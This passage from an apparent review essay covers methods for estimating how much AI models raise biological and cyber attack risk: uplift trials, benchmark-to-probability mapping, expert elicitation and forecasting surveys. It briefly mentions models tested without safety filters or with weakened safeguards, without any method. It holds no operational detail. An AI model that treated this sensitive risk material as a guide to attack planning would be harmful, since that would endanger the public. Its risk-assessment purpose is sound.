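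Incident reports avoid the problem of stand-ins because they describe real users working on real projects. In one of Anthropic's cases, the company read a researcher's exchanges with Claude and judged the help mostly clerical. This is a rough estimate of uplift, since Anthropic could not compare the researcher with one working without Claude or see what happened in the laboratory.

### Written plans and virology questions

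The early trials tested planning. In RAND's 2024 study, 45 people worked in 15 teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts scored how viable each team's plan for a biological attack was, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the chatbot had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old and because a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect.

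*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a much larger planning study, which Amazon ran on an unnamed model before its release. The study had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, about 140 of them in biology. Those in biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They planned an attack by a lone actor with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. Some worked with the model from the start, some worked without it, and some planned without it on the first day and revised their plan with it on the second.

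Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model then estimated the chance of success at each stage. These estimates are much closer to the inputs a causal chain requires than the scores out of 10 that Walsh had to treat as probabilities. They are still guesses, because nobody carried out the plans.

The study found "material uplift" only in the radiological scenario, and Amazon reports that the model no longer showed it after changes to its training and filters. The study found none in biology, although experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19% of cases. The expert panels' lowest average estimates gave plans made with the model a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

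The answer "none" depends on how material uplift was defined. An effect counted only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested, was at least a tenth of the measure's full range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. For a probability, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points, so a model that raised the chance of completing a step from 2% to 7% would show no material uplift, even though it would multiply the risk from the whole chain by 3.5. The rule avoids false alarms but misses some real effects, and it will miss most of them at the steps where novices usually fail.

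The comparison of revised plans has the opposite bias. Participants had an extra day to revise their plans with the model, and no group had the same extra day without it, so any improvement could have come partly from the added time.

Studies of biological knowledge find much larger effects. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, and test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model on this test had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Their study, led by the AI data company Scale AI, tested whether novices could draw on that ability. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet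 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had taken.

The number probably isn't a simple average of the gains on each test, because the largest gain the paper reports on any test is about fourfold. The sample is also smaller than the total of 57 participants suggests. Of these, 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one long programming task each. Only the other ten, who had no scientific background, answered the multiple-choice questions, including the virology ones. Each of them answered many questions, switching between working with and without AI.

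The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. Some participants evidently did not ask for the right help, or did not use the help they got. An assessor who assumes that a novice with a model performs as well as the model alone will therefore overestimate what novices can do today. The gap could shrink even without a new model, as people get used to relying on AI.

### The laboratory trial

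Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether answers like these help anyone do the work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. At the average attendance, participants spent more than 22,000 hours there in total. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus, using a benign stand-in. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

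Half of them could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in, and those assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was success at all three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Among individual tasks, the largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

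Counting only final success misses partial progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. AI gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but it often recommended the wrong materials for a later task that involved designing genetic material. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how someone else does the work.

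Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models, so newer AI does not explain why the gain was fourfold on questions but almost zero in finished laboratory work. The tasks and the people differed, but this gap is still the clearest reason not to use a test score directly as the estimate for the production step.

### What a null result leaves open

In the laboratory trial, people with AI completed the central tasks an estimated 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. This gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the matching upper end is a coincidence), and about an 86% chance that AI helps.

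If the same ratios applied to the invented group's production step, the results would be:

| | Ratio (95% interval) | Production succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| Main result | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 16% (5–52%) | 3.2 (1.0–10.5) |
| Pooled estimate | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 28% (15–52%) | 5.7 (3.0–10.5) |

The trial's data are consistent with AI causing six or seven extra deaths a year, and also with a reduction, so an official who read only "no significant difference" might wrongly conclude that AI adds nothing. The trial does make some claims hard to believe, such as that mid-2025 models gave most novices the skills to make a virus, because even a tenfold increase in success would almost certainly have shown up.

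The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what a small trial could and could not have detected, which any assessor who uses a null result needs to know.

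The pooled estimate of 1.42 is more useful for a simulation, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. The estimate also applies to one task at a time. An assessor who applied it to each of the three central tasks would nearly triple the estimated chance of completing them all, since 1.42³ is about 2.9. The researchers' model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three together.

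*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that uplift studies should not seek statistical power at all. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that a rich description of how people work with AI is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. They may be right when the aim is to decide which step to worry about. The finding about wrong materials, for example, points to what a better model would need to fix. But the risk formula requires a number, which an assessor with only a description would have to guess.

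Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a few unusually able or persistent people could account for most successful attacks, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled actors. A trial in which nine people succeed in total provides almost no evidence about whether AI helps such people more than others.

### The steps that nobody tested

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, objected that research on AI and biology had focused on access to information, which is usually only an early part of an attack; an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent. They found no study linking better access to information with success at the later steps. They concluded that the chatbots of the time posed no immediate risk, and recommended analysing the whole chain of steps.

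Their objection combines two claims, and the first is stronger. The first is that a better quiz score may not raise the chance of production at all, because knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it. The laboratory trial supports this. The second is that an attack may remain unlikely even if AI helps with one step, because the other steps are so hard. That is true of the absolute risk, but if AI doubles the chance of production and changes nothing else, it doubles the risk from the whole chain, however hard the other steps are. Whether doubling a small risk matters depends on the size of the harm, and for an epidemic it might.

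They also treat the lack of a significant difference in the early RAND and OpenAI trials as evidence that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk. Those trials were probably too small to detect a meaningful increase.

Later work addresses part of the objection. Hong and colleagues moved from questions to physical work, but they supplied the laboratory, left out the acquisition of materials and tested the tasks separately. They warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project. Gupta and colleagues covered the chain from acquisition to release, including evasion of the authorities, but only in written plans. Neither study shows whether someone who succeeds at one step with AI's help is more likely to succeed at the next. For preparing and releasing an agent, and for escaping detection, an assessor mostly has expert opinion about written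 plans. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also cautioned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

Researchers could safely narrow part of this gap by studying how people acquire supplies and set up a workspace for harmless projects with similar practical demands.

### Mapping benchmark scores to step probabilities

A benchmark can also help with the estimate if experts supply the missing link. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's six-step method to nine cyberattack scenarios in this way. For each step they chose a key risk indicator, then told experts the hardest benchmark task that a model could complete. The experts estimated the probability that an attacker with that model would succeed at the step:

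P(sᵢ given sᵢ₋₁ and B)

Here sᵢ is success at the step, sᵢ₋₁ is success at the step before it and B is the hardest benchmark task the model solves. For the invented group, experts might put the chance of production at 20% if the model can solve only easy laboratory problems, 25% if it can solve moderate ones and 40% if it can solve the hardest. When a new model comes out, the assessor runs the benchmark and looks up the matching probability. The experts need to meet again only when their judgement of what the tasks mean is out of date.

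Murray and colleagues looked for benchmarks that models had not yet mastered, that were scored in a fixed way, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. They reviewed about two dozen and used two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws but no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and had an expert check part of the result.

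Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters for phishing and many other attacks. The team used them for such steps anyway, assuming that general progress would show up in both. This is the weakest part of the mapping, because an expert told that a model can solve a hard cryptography puzzle has to guess how well it writes a fraudulent email.

The work is also slow. For one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, nine human experts each estimated ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, then revised all 50 estimates in a second round. For the full set of nine scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

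With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Estimated risk rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The gains showed no clear pattern across attackers. Depending on the scenario, the part of the formula that mattered most was the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage, but never the number of attempts per attacker.

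To compare these contributions, Murray and colleagues divided the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each factor, which suits factors that multiply. In the invented biological example, AI raised attempts by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 2, for a combined factor of 3. Attempts would get log 1.5 / log 3, or 37% of the credit, and the chance of success would get the other 63%.

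In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a top-level state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to come from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline's most likely value is 10 attackers, but a small chance of a much larger number pulls the average up to 25. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 12 and gives a narrow, symmetric range around it, the average drops to 12 and the risk appears to halve, even though the expert's best guess went up.

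The simulated experts also differed from the human experts in the one scenario that both groups estimated. Their probabilities for individual steps were within 15% of the human estimates, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results for the other eight scenarios come only from simulated experts.

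Unlike biology, cybersecurity has a decent baseline. The team could draw on police and government figures, security companies' reports and detailed case studies, and could choose the steps from an established public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It could therefore describe nine different attacks, from amateur fraud to state espionage, and ask experts only how AI would change the baseline figures. The data still have gaps. Attackers publicise their successes, victims hide the attacks they suffer, and success rates for single steps, broken down by type of attacker and defender, are rare.

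Even this baseline will become outdated. Much of it comes from the two or three years before the risk models were built, when the team believes attackers made little use of AI. New incident data will increasingly include AI-assisted attacks, so analysts will have to separate those out or keep relying on old figures. The benchmarks will become less useful too. The best AI models' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to between 55% and 60% during 2025, and once a model solves every task, the mapping cannot reflect further improvement.

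A biological version could use virology questions as its indicator and the laboratory trial as an anchor. Experts would learn how the mid-2025 models had scored on the questions and how little they had helped in the laboratory, then estimate the effect of a model with a higher score. They would need the anchor because specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated AI's effect before the trial's results were known. The forecasts were that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

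### Automating the estimates

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, tried to estimate each step's chance of success without asking experts. They have an AI model write instructions for an attack and split these into steps, each of which either succeeds or fails. For each step, a program finds the 20 most similar pieces of text in a collection with known results and uses their success rate as the estimate. The score is the product of these probabilities and the average number of casualties in past attacks of the same kind.

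In one case, a small open-weight model with weakened safeguards produced instructions with an estimated 1.18% chance of success. Multiplying that by 49.6, the average number of casualties in past attacks, gave a score of about 0.58 casualties per attempt. Two human raters with doctoral-level training put the chance of success at 16.5%, which would make the score 14 times higher. In a second case, the two estimates were much closer, at 0.82% and 0.5%.

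The method assumes that the attacker cannot check facts, asks only once and uses the first answer. Real users ask follow-up questions, so this assumption makes the score too low. The method also assumes that correct information is enough to succeed, which makes the score too high, and the laboratory trial is strong evidence against this. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Kim and Potluri state that deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the final score by only about 1%. Their derivation covers only deviations that average out. If the estimates are all a little too low, the errors compound along the chain. To get a yearly toll, Kim and Potluri multiply by 30 attempts a year, a number based on mass killings in the United States in 2017. That is 150 times the rate in the invented example, and using it assumes that every such killer would have tried a biological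 or chemical weapon.

They recommend treating the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but consider it reliable for comparing safeguards because, they argue, it always moves in the right direction. It may not, because every extra step in the instructions multiplies the score by a number below one. A model that left out half the steps could therefore score as more dangerous than one that listed them all, even though the incomplete instructions would be less likely to work.

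## Getting usable numbers from experts

Most of the numbers in a biological risk model have to come from judgement. A trial may suggest that AI raises success at a laboratory task by 40%, but somebody still has to estimate how AI would change the chances of success for four people with no laboratory of their own. If an assessor asks specialists for estimates as a group, they may follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting their estimates that limits this influence.

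In the best-known procedure, Delphi, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide. Experts make a first estimate alone, discuss the results as a group and then make a second estimate, but they don't have to agree or change their answers. The assessor then combines the second estimates.

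### One question in two rounds

Take the production step for the invented group of four, which succeeds 20% of the time without AI. The assessor wants to know how often it would succeed if the group had a particular AI model. Each expert reads the whole scenario and the evidence about the model, then answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
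3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

An expert might give a lowest plausible estimate of 15%, a highest of 60%, a best guess of 25%, and 80% confidence that the range contains the true value, with written reasons. Asking for the range before the best guess guards against overconfidence, since people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

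The assessor needs the last answer to interpret the range. This expert sees a 20% chance that the true value lies outside it. If the assessor splits that evenly, there is a 10% chance that the value is below 15% and a 10% chance that it is above 60%. If the expert had given the same range with only 50% confidence, an even split would leave a 25% chance on each side.

The best guess is usually the value an expert thinks most likely, which people find easier to give than an average. But the risk formula needs an average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as attempts per year, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution whose average is

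(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If an expert thinks 0.2 attempts a year most likely but considers anything from 0.05 to 2 possible, the average is 0.475, more than twice the best guess. An assessor who put best guesses straight into the formula would therefore underestimate the risk whenever the uncertainty is mostly on the high side.

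In the discussion, a facilitator concentrates on the largest disagreements. A second expert whose best guess for production is 70% may have assumed the group could try repeatedly for a year, while the first assumed a single try. The assessor can settle that by giving both experts the same definition. If they also disagree about whether written advice can replace practice, the second round should preserve that disagreement.

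The discussion can also catch mistakes. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues noticed that one of their nine experts had given a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for AI models of every ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were no less confident when they disagreed with the group. They could have been right, but a facilitator should ask them what they knew that the others didn't.

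### Choosing and briefing a biological panel

Few people know both AI and biology well, so a panel has to combine different kinds of expertise. For the group-of-four scenario, it needs people who have worked with viruses in a laboratory, people who have studied or investigated terrorists, and epidemiologists to estimate the deaths. Somebody who has watched novices use AI in a laboratory would be especially useful. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments, to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

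The same experts estimate every step of a scenario, because estimating one step helps them estimate the others. In biology it may be better to let experts skip some questions, since a virologist's guess about police surveillance may not be very useful. Everyone should still read the full scenario, so that they all have the same attackers in mind.

The experts who agree to take part may not be typical. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine accepted. If people who worry about AI are more willing to give up several weeks, the panel's estimates will be too high. An easy way to check would be to ask everyone who declines for a single quick estimate.

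Before the first round, the panel needs precise definitions, historical rates, accounts of past plots and the results of AI tests, including tests that found no effect. Practising on questions with known answers also helps, because specialists may have little experience of giving probabilities. Someone is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

Experts also need to know what their range should cover. Suppose an expert believes that skilled groups succeed 80% of the time and unskilled groups 5%. If the question is about the average success rate across groups, "5% to 80%" is the wrong answer. The expert may be quite sure that the average is near 20%, and the range should reflect uncertainty about that average.

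Written reasons can be a problem, because a good explanation of why an attack would work may help someone carry it out. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament for 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists. Each group discussed its forecasts among themselves before the two groups mixed. For questions about catastrophic pathogens, however, the organisers collected numbers without reasons, to avoid spreading dangerous information. The two groups disagreed substantially about the risk of a biological catastrophe and had little chance to find out why. A small panel could probably discuss more if it worked under confidentiality rules and described attacks only by function.

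### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts estimate the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The arithmetic mean is about 1.7%, the median is 0.1%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.17%. If such an epidemic would kill 300,000 people on average, the expected toll is about 5,100, 300 or 510 deaths a year, respectively. A regulator whose limit is an annual chance of 1% would reject the AI model based on the arithmetic mean but allow it based on either of the others.

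The three methods also respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 5% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 50% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 0.37% |
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 5% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The risk then has a one-in-three chance of being 5%, and that possibility accounts for 98% of the mean. Using the arithmetic mean means taking precautions in case the most worried expert is right, even if the other two think the danger is tiny.

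The geometric mean works well when all three experts are estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It gives very low answers as much influence as very high ones, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median is the middle expert's answer, so a wild answer or a typing error has little effect on it. But it would stay at 0.1% even if the most worried expert had excellent evidence for 50%.

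Murray and colleagues use the median to summarise the first round, so that outliers do not dominate the discussion. For the final result, their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses that expert's answers for the whole chain. This gives each expert equal weight, so the average result equals the arithmetic mean of their separate risk estimates. It also avoids combining one expert's estimate for a careful group with another's for a reckless one.

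For expected deaths, the arithmetic mean seems the best default, because the risk formula is also an average over things that might be true. But here the assessor should first find out why the third expert said 5%. If that expert was counting laboratory accidents, almost the whole mean comes from a misunderstanding. The assessor should also choose the method for combining answers before seeing any of them, since with these three it would be easy to pick a method that gave the preferred result. The report should include the individual answers alongside the combined one.

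### Two older surveys of biological risk

In 2005, the office of the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 national security specialists. On average, they put the chance of a major biological attack somewhere in the world at about 20% within five years and about a third within ten. No such attack followed in those ten years, but their average forecast implied about a two-in-three chance of no attack. The absence of an attack is much stronger evidence against the forecast of anyone on the panel who had said 90%.

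Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi survey of about 60 specialists in *Science* in 2015. On average, the specialists put the chance of a large-scale biological attack in the next ten years at a little under 60%, but individual answers ran from about 1% to 100%, and few were close to the average. The following decade also passed without a known attack of that kind. If both panels' averages had been correct, the chance of two decades without such an attack would still have been almost 30%, so we can't conclude from this record that the panels were badly wrong.

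### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises what was then the largest study of expert views on how AI might help people use biological weapons. The institute, which also helped run a survey that Righetti used for his model, recruited 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The experts included heads of leading laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The institute does not list a group chosen for its knowledge of terrorists, although the number of attempted attacks is one of the most uncertain parts of the problem.

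The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do and under scenarios with added safeguards. The experts' median answers included:

| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
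| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from getting round an AI model's restrictions, a ban on releasing frontier models' parameters, and a legal duty for companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine-tenths of the increase if governments and companies put them into practice.

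The experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

A second survey gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that the experts would now put the risk at 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people after o3 had reached that score. The respondents' median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline.

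The two panels were not the same, so this is not a direct test. But there are good reasons why a conditional forecast might be too high. The question draws attention to one frightening ability. Also, experts who expect a result after 2030 but are asked to imagine it in early 2026 will probably assume that AI has also improved at many other things. To isolate the effect of the test score, an assessor has to ask experts to hold everything else fixed, or ask them again after the score arrives.

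These surveys also count accidental pathogen releases, as Parry and colleagues say explicitly of theirs. The figures therefore cannot go straight into a model of deliberate misuse. A panel would have to estimate what share of each figure comes from attacks.

### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

The second survey was mainly about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better overall than novices without it. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people would complete all three central tasks.

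| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' estimates came closest to the success rates and virologists' were furthest away, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for beginners. The samples were small, though, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

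A risk model also requires the ratio between the two columns, which the virologists estimated better. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed but expected AI to make less difference. Dividing one group median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals thought, but the comparison suggests that an assessor should consult both kinds of people and check separately how well they predict the baseline and the uplift.

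Three months later, 65 of the participants gave new forecasts after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten of them superforecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The answers also became much closer together. In the first survey, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Only agreement that came from the evidence would justify more confidence, and nobody can tell how much of it did, because the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results and may have moved toward the group.

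Forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They raised their median outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. This smaller increase can be consistent with a fivefold rise in novices' chance of production, because novices are responsible for only part of the risk. If they accounted for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points, multiplying their part by five and leaving the rest alone would give exactly 0.7%. An assessor can use this arithmetic to see what a panel's answers imply, and then ask whether the members believe that novices account for a third of the risk.

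### AI models as simulated experts

SaferAI's cyberattack study simulated experts by giving one AI model five detailed professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each estimate, the model had to analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, criticise its own reasoning and then give a number. SaferAI also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past.

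Murray and colleagues describe several checks on the method. The simulated experts could judge from descriptions which hacking tasks would take people longer. Their estimates changed in sensible directions when the attacker became more skilled or the defences improved. When the team described an AI model's ability using two different benchmarks, the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These results show that the method is fairly consistent, but not that its estimates are accurate.

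In an earlier test, the simulated experts closely matched only one of two human groups. In the later ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But the people and the AI models started from the same baseline figures, and a probability that is already 60% cannot rise very far, so quite different methods of reasoning could still produce similar answers.

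The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which have no upper limit. Because these three quantities are multiplied together to estimate risk, halving all of them would cut the estimate to an eighth.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts. Five profiles given to one AI model share its training and blind spots, so they are not five independent opinions. Adding more profiles would smooth out random variation but leave the shared errors in place. In some cases, the simulated experts even estimated that attackers would benefit less from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although that model could by definition solve the easier tasks too. The team suggests that the simulated experts may have been reacting to how relevant the task looked.

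Even if simulated experts had agreed closely with people, that would not have shown that their estimates were accurate, since people can be wrong. A better test would be to have simulated experts predict the result of a new laboratory trial before it is published. The 2025 trial is no longer suitable because its results may be in the training data of newer AI models. Until someone runs such a test in biology, simulated experts are more useful for practising an elicitation and finding badly worded questions than for supplying the final numbers.

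### Planting false estimates

SaferAI also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers. Murray and colleagues took a baseline scenario with 12 probabilities, changed three of them, and rewrote the reasons to match. They raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cut the third from 90% to 25%. They then gave the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three changed values and each time favored a change toward the original. The team concluded that, at least for cyberattacks, the review process works as planned.

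The evidence for that is weak because it comes from one reviewer, who knew the scenario might contain false values and so had a reason to look for them. He called the first two only "a little high", and might have let them pass in an ordinary review. Most importantly, his response to the nine genuine estimates isn't reported. If he objected to all 12 estimates, he was bound to catch the three false ones. A reviewer who picked nine at random would catch all three 38% of the time.

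A stronger version would use several reviewers, give some of them a scenario with no false values, and report every objection. It would be especially worthwhile in biology because nobody has experience of deliberate epidemics comparable to that of cybersecurity experts, who have seen many real attacks and can tell when a success rate looks odd. If biologists could not tell an invented estimate from a panel's considered one, the panel's estimate would deserve little weight.

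### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics of numerical estimates can cite the researchers who produce them. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact results of their cyberattack study. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to modelling AI risk. Anterola and colleagues call the inputs to their own cyber calculation illustrative and would replace them partly with estimates from the IDEA protocol. A sceptic could object that the new estimates would still be guesses, even if they looked more official.

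A figure such as 0.3% is easy to quote without its range, and a reader may assume that someone measured it. Elicitation can organize experts' opinions, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are harder to prove wrong than numbers. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyberattack losses tenfold and losses stay flat, the modelers know they have to revisit it, whereas they could go on defending a prediction of a "significant" increase. Words can also hide disagreement. Two experts might both call a risk significant when one means 0.1% a year and the other means 5%, and risks of those sizes would justify very different safeguards.

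The reply is weaker for biology, where the final estimate is almost impossible to check, because a decade without an epidemic would be likely at either 0.3% or 1.5% a year. But experts can also make numerical forecasts about nearer events, and these have already been informative. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Nobody would have discovered either mistake if the experts had said only that AI would make "significant" progress and give "meaningful" help.

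The better way to avoid false precision is to publish numbers that show how uncertain they are. Before the laboratory trial, the middle half of forecasters put the risk at roughly between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100 a year. That range is less reassuring to a regulator than a single figure of 0.3%, but it also shows that a decision that depends on the risk being below 0.5% has very little support.

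## Scenario methods compared with other ways of assessing risk

Experts' estimates of the risk can differ a hundredfold or more, so a regulator might reasonably ask whether another method would be more useful. A developer or government could replace scenario assessment with one of three other methods: capability thresholds, safety cases or tabletop exercises. Fault trees, event trees, failure mode analysis, STPA and Bayesian networks are tools for building a scenario or calculating its result. Risk bands keep the scenario and replace only its numbers, using broad categories instead.

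### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold requires only test results. If a model scores above a certain level, or experts conclude that it could give a certain kind of help, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. The developer gets a yes-or-no answer without estimating how many people want to start an epidemic.

A simple score threshold leaves out much that affects risk, including how a model is released. Two models with the same score fall on the same side of the threshold even if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other, though attackers could do more with the downloadable model. Jackson and colleagues add that a threshold doesn't measure absolute risk, so it can't be used to tell whether safeguards are proportionate to the danger. They also find phrases such as "meaningful uplift" too vague to enforce consistently.

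A threshold is still the better choice when a decision can't wait for a risk model, or when an outcome would be unacceptable to the decision-makers at any plausible frequency. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability. A scenario can also help to set the threshold. If experts have estimated the risk at several levels of benchmark performance, a developer can find the level at which the risk becomes too high.

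### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that "this model will not significantly help a novice carry out a biological attack". The developer supports this with narrower claims, for instance that the model lacks certain knowledge and that its safeguards block most harmful requests, and gives evidence for each. The developer also lists "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail.

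A developer writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support the claim, while someone building scenarios looks for ways harm could happen. Touzet and colleagues argue that a convincing case can therefore miss whole routes to harm. It may also replace an untestable claim, such as "would not help an attacker", with a testable one, such as "fails this benchmark". They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who worried that people writing safety cases would mainly notice supporting evidence, and suggested that they try to show the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues mostly work for SaferAI, which develops scenario methods, but the criticism seems right.

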